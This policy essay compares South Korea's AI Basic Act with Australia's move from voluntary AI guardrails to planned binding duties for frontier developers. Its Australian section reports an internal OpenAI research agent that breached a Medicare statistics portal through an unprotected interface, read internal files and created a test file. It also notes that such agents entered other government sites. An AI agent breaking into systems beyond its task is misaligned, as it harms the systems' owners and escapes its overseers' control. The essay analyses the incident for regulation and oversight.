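South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who used to lead AI research at LG, called the Act a "critical institutional foundation" for that aim. Article 1 of the law lists strengthening national competitiveness among its purposes, along with protecting human rights. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) credits Korea with being the first country to combine AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation in a single statute, but warns that the "blunt regulatory mandates" threaten to undermine the rest.

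The ministry reduced that risk mostly by postponing enforcement. During the grace period it will not investigate or penalise companies, and a support desk helps them work out whether the Act applies to them. The period lasts until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. Korean companies have a good argument for requesting an extension, because the EU has delayed its own high-risk rules until December 2027.

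Government support for a start-up can exceed the Act's maximum fine. Under a separate programme, Unicorn Bridge, the government plans to choose 50 AI companies and give each 600 million won in subsidies, 20 times the maximum fine, plus 10 billion won in special guarantees. The Act itself provides for research, data centres and help for small firms. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes articles added since the original law, on helping to pay for the use of AI and on establishing research institutes.

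Critics outside industry thought the government had conceded too much. When it published the draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hurt competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* described the result as "largely an empty shell", sparing most businesses that use AI without building it. That description is harsh for the labelling rules but fair for the safety duties, which currently apply to no model.

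The Act can do little by itself to make Korea a top-three AI power. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked Korea fourth of 36 countries in 2024, helped by its skilled workers, good internet infrastructure and public enthusiasm for AI. But ECFR's list of the world's 64 best language models includes none from Korea. The Act's safety duties cannot explain this absence, because no Korean developer has to meet them yet.

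### Changes since January 2026

Parliament voted to amend the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had taken effect. Some changes, including a reorganisation of the national AI strategy council, applied from January. The rest applied from 21 July and, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), mainly promote the use of AI. Public bodies must now give AI products priority when they consider purchases, and the government checks which products qualify.

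The July changes also help people who have difficulty using AI. The draft decree included in this group job seekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break and employees of small firms outside the capital region, on the grounds that expensive, powerful AI services could leave them behind. These measures may increase demand for Korean products, though foreign suppliers could also benefit.

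Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported on 21 July that parliament was still working on further laws to support the industry. Companies were still raising concerns about the criteria for high-impact AI, as they had before the Act took effect. Because the ministry promised to hold off on fines, no company can have been fined yet, so the first year cannot show whether Korean and foreign firms are treated equally.

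A larger revision may follow. The government's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes regulatory innovation one of its twelve priorities, and Park says item 34 of the plan calls for amendments to correct the Act's structure. If parliament separated the roles of developers and deployers more clearly, some duties could shift from start-ups to the large companies that buy their systems. If the grace period ended before parliament decided, the ministry would have to either extend it again or start fining companies under definitions that the government's own strategy council wants to change.

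## Australia's choice against binding rules, before and after a breach

In December 2025, seven weeks before South Korea's AI law took effect, Australia's government chose to rely on existing laws instead of adopting the ten "mandatory guardrails" it had been considering for companies that develop or use AI. Eleven months later, it announced binding safety duties for frontier developers. Between the two decisions, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach only partly explains the reversal, because ministers had promised a different kind of mandatory AI standards before they knew about it.

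### The ten guardrails of 2024

In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the government's plan in a proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, such as software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable. The government also proposed applying them to every general-purpose model, arguing that nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model. The paper set no computation threshold, so a start-up's small general-purpose model would have come under the same rules as OpenAI's largest. However, the government asked whether less risky models should have fewer duties.

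The guardrails would have required a developer to publish how it assigned responsibility for compliance, manage foreseeable risks, secure its systems, and disclose its data sources. It would have had to test the model before release, monitor it afterwards, make human control possible, and give business customers the information they needed to handle risks. It would also have had to keep records for outside assessors and certify that it complied with the other guardrails. Two more guardrails covered telling people when they were dealing with AI and letting them challenge its decisions.

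The department wanted to give each duty to the company best able to carry it out. The developer of a general-purpose model would have dealt with all its foreseeable uses, while an Australian bank that bought the model would have assessed only its own use. That would have put much of the burden on foreign companies, since, as the department noted, most highly capable models came from abroad. The department also wanted the rules to match those of the EU and Canada so that developers would not have to repeat work.

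The paper left open whether to write the guardrails into existing laws, pass a framework law or adopt a single AI Act. The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

### The decision of December 2025 and the economic case for it

The government announced its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, bases regulation on Australia's "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" and doesn't mention the guardrails. It assigns a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators, but doesn't describe any power to make developers hand over their models.

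Observers disagreed about how final the decision was. The law firm MinterEllison concluded in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and the guardrails would not become mandatory. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described a pause that gave business what it wanted. The official chapter supports either reading, because in it the government also promises that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

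The best-known economic argument came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. In August 2025 it advised pausing the guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. It also estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over that period, and 4.3% of an economy of roughly A$2.7 trillion is A$116 billion. 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025) linked the A$116 billion figure to the plan. The estimate does not measure how much of that gain the guardrails would have cost.

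The department had used a very similar number to argue for guardrails. Its 2024 paper cited an estimate by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia that generative AI alone could contribute A$45 billion to A$115 billion, and argued that low public trust was slowing adoption. On that view, guardrails would help Australia obtain the gain. A 1% change in the A$116 billion would be worth A$1.16 billion, but neither estimate shows whether guardrails would be more likely to reduce the gain or to raise it by increasing adoption.

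Distrust of AI is common in Australia. In a JWS Research survey of August 2026, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But the survey doesn't show that guardrails would have changed these views, or that Australians would have used AI more if they had trusted it.

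### How the agent got in and how Canberra found out

The agent was an internal OpenAI system assigned to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and found that the server would carry out instructions sent without a password through the public reporting interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

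OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, separate from Medicare's main one.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public address that receives security tips.

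| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in. The agent may have done little harm, but a criminal could have found the same flaw in that time. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had created to monitor such risks, learned of the breach only on 19 September.

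Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites.

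### Whether the guardrails would have changed the outcome

The guardrails would probably not have prevented the breach. The 2024 paper was about companies "developing and deploying AI in Australia", whereas this agent was an unreleased model that an American company was evaluating. Its main connection to Australia was the server it broke into. OpenAI does sell other models to Australians, so a broad law could have required it to manage risks throughout its business. But the government never drafted such a law, which would have had to be in force by June 2026.

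If the law had covered OpenAI's internal work, the duties on risk management, testing and human control would have been relevant. Real-time monitoring could have alerted staff when the agent began to probe the portal. OpenAI introduced such monitoring after the incidents, which suggests it was technically possible. However, the guardrails might not have required it during an internal test.

The guardrails would not necessarily have brought earlier notice either. The paper's summary of the ten included nothing about reporting incidents to the government. A reporting deadline would have been more useful. Under the 72-hour limit planned in New York and Illinois, which would run from discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by about 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. California's 15-day limit would have brought the report forward by two weeks. Neither limit would have shortened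 the 54 days before OpenAI's internal record, and a report to the same inbox could still have taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI has since reported faster without a new law, telling the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But it did so under close public scrutiny, days before its executive was due to testify. A legal deadline would also apply without that scrutiny, and to developers less worried about their reputation in Australia.

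One breach can't settle the economic argument of December 2025. The guardrails never took effect, so the episode doesn't show what they would have cost Australian firms or whether dropping them attracted investment. It also doesn't show that their absence made Australia a target. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and in October the European Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about such break-ins. The breach is better evidence against relying on a developer to decide when to report, although that evidence comes from a single company. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched its records and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

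### From data centre standards to frontier AI duties

On 15 July 2026, almost two months before OpenAI's email, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI (*AI in Australia's interests*). Their detailed commitments concerned the electricity and water that large data centres use, and artists' control over the use of their work in training. The announcement listed no safety duties for frontier models, so it only partly reversed the voluntary approach, though the law firm White & Case took it as a reversal (*Australian AI Update*).

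It is unclear when the government decided to include frontier models. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a mid-October ABC report, says ministers had "previously" planned legislation on both data centres and frontier models, but gives no date. The breach may therefore have strengthened or accelerated an existing plan.

The inquiry, a joint parliamentary committee, sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended that companies give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in the country.

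On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards.

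| | Guardrails of 2024 | Plan of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | High-risk AI and all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Outside checks | Certification of compliance | Independent evaluation of models |
| Incidents | No reporting duty among the ten headings | Rapid notice to the government |
| Enforcement | Left open | A new regulator with "significant penalties" |

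The new plan is narrower and would spare most Australian companies direct duties. It is also better suited to the breach, because it covers development as well as sale and its duties depend on whether a company operates in Australia. OpenAI could not escape them by training its models in America, but it could by leaving the Australian market. The government has not yet defined a frontier company, an incident or "rapidly", or said how large the penalties would be. Ministers expect parliament to pass the law in 2027.

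Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate government review of the breach. The review suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents. These aims can conflict, because a company that expects prosecution has a reason to keep quiet about a breach the victim has not noticed. To address this, the review proposed stopping regulators from using a company's mandatory report to penalise it, while still letting them investigate independently.

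The inquiry's final report, which made 46 recommendations, proposed giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that developers training abroad might meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Developers would then not have to host a separate team for every country, but Australia would depend on its partners' access, which is uncertain, as Britain found in September.

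Early access for Australian agencies would be easier to enforce because it would apply where the training took place. But it would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal unless OpenAI had trained it in Australia. It could also work against the government's investment policy. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* lists unlocking AI training in Australia among the new office's tasks, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. A developer that disliked the condition could train elsewhere and still sell to Australians, leaving Australia without the investment or the early access.

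The cost of looking for incidents could matter more to a smaller developer than the cost of reporting them. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review past runs, using about 7,000 graphics chips. A start-up would have far fewer records to search, but it would still need monitoring tools and staff. Under the 2024 guardrails, an Australian developer of a modest general-purpose model would have had to pay for monitoring after release. The November plan would exempt that developer if parliament limits "frontier AI" to what the government now describes as the most sophisticated models.
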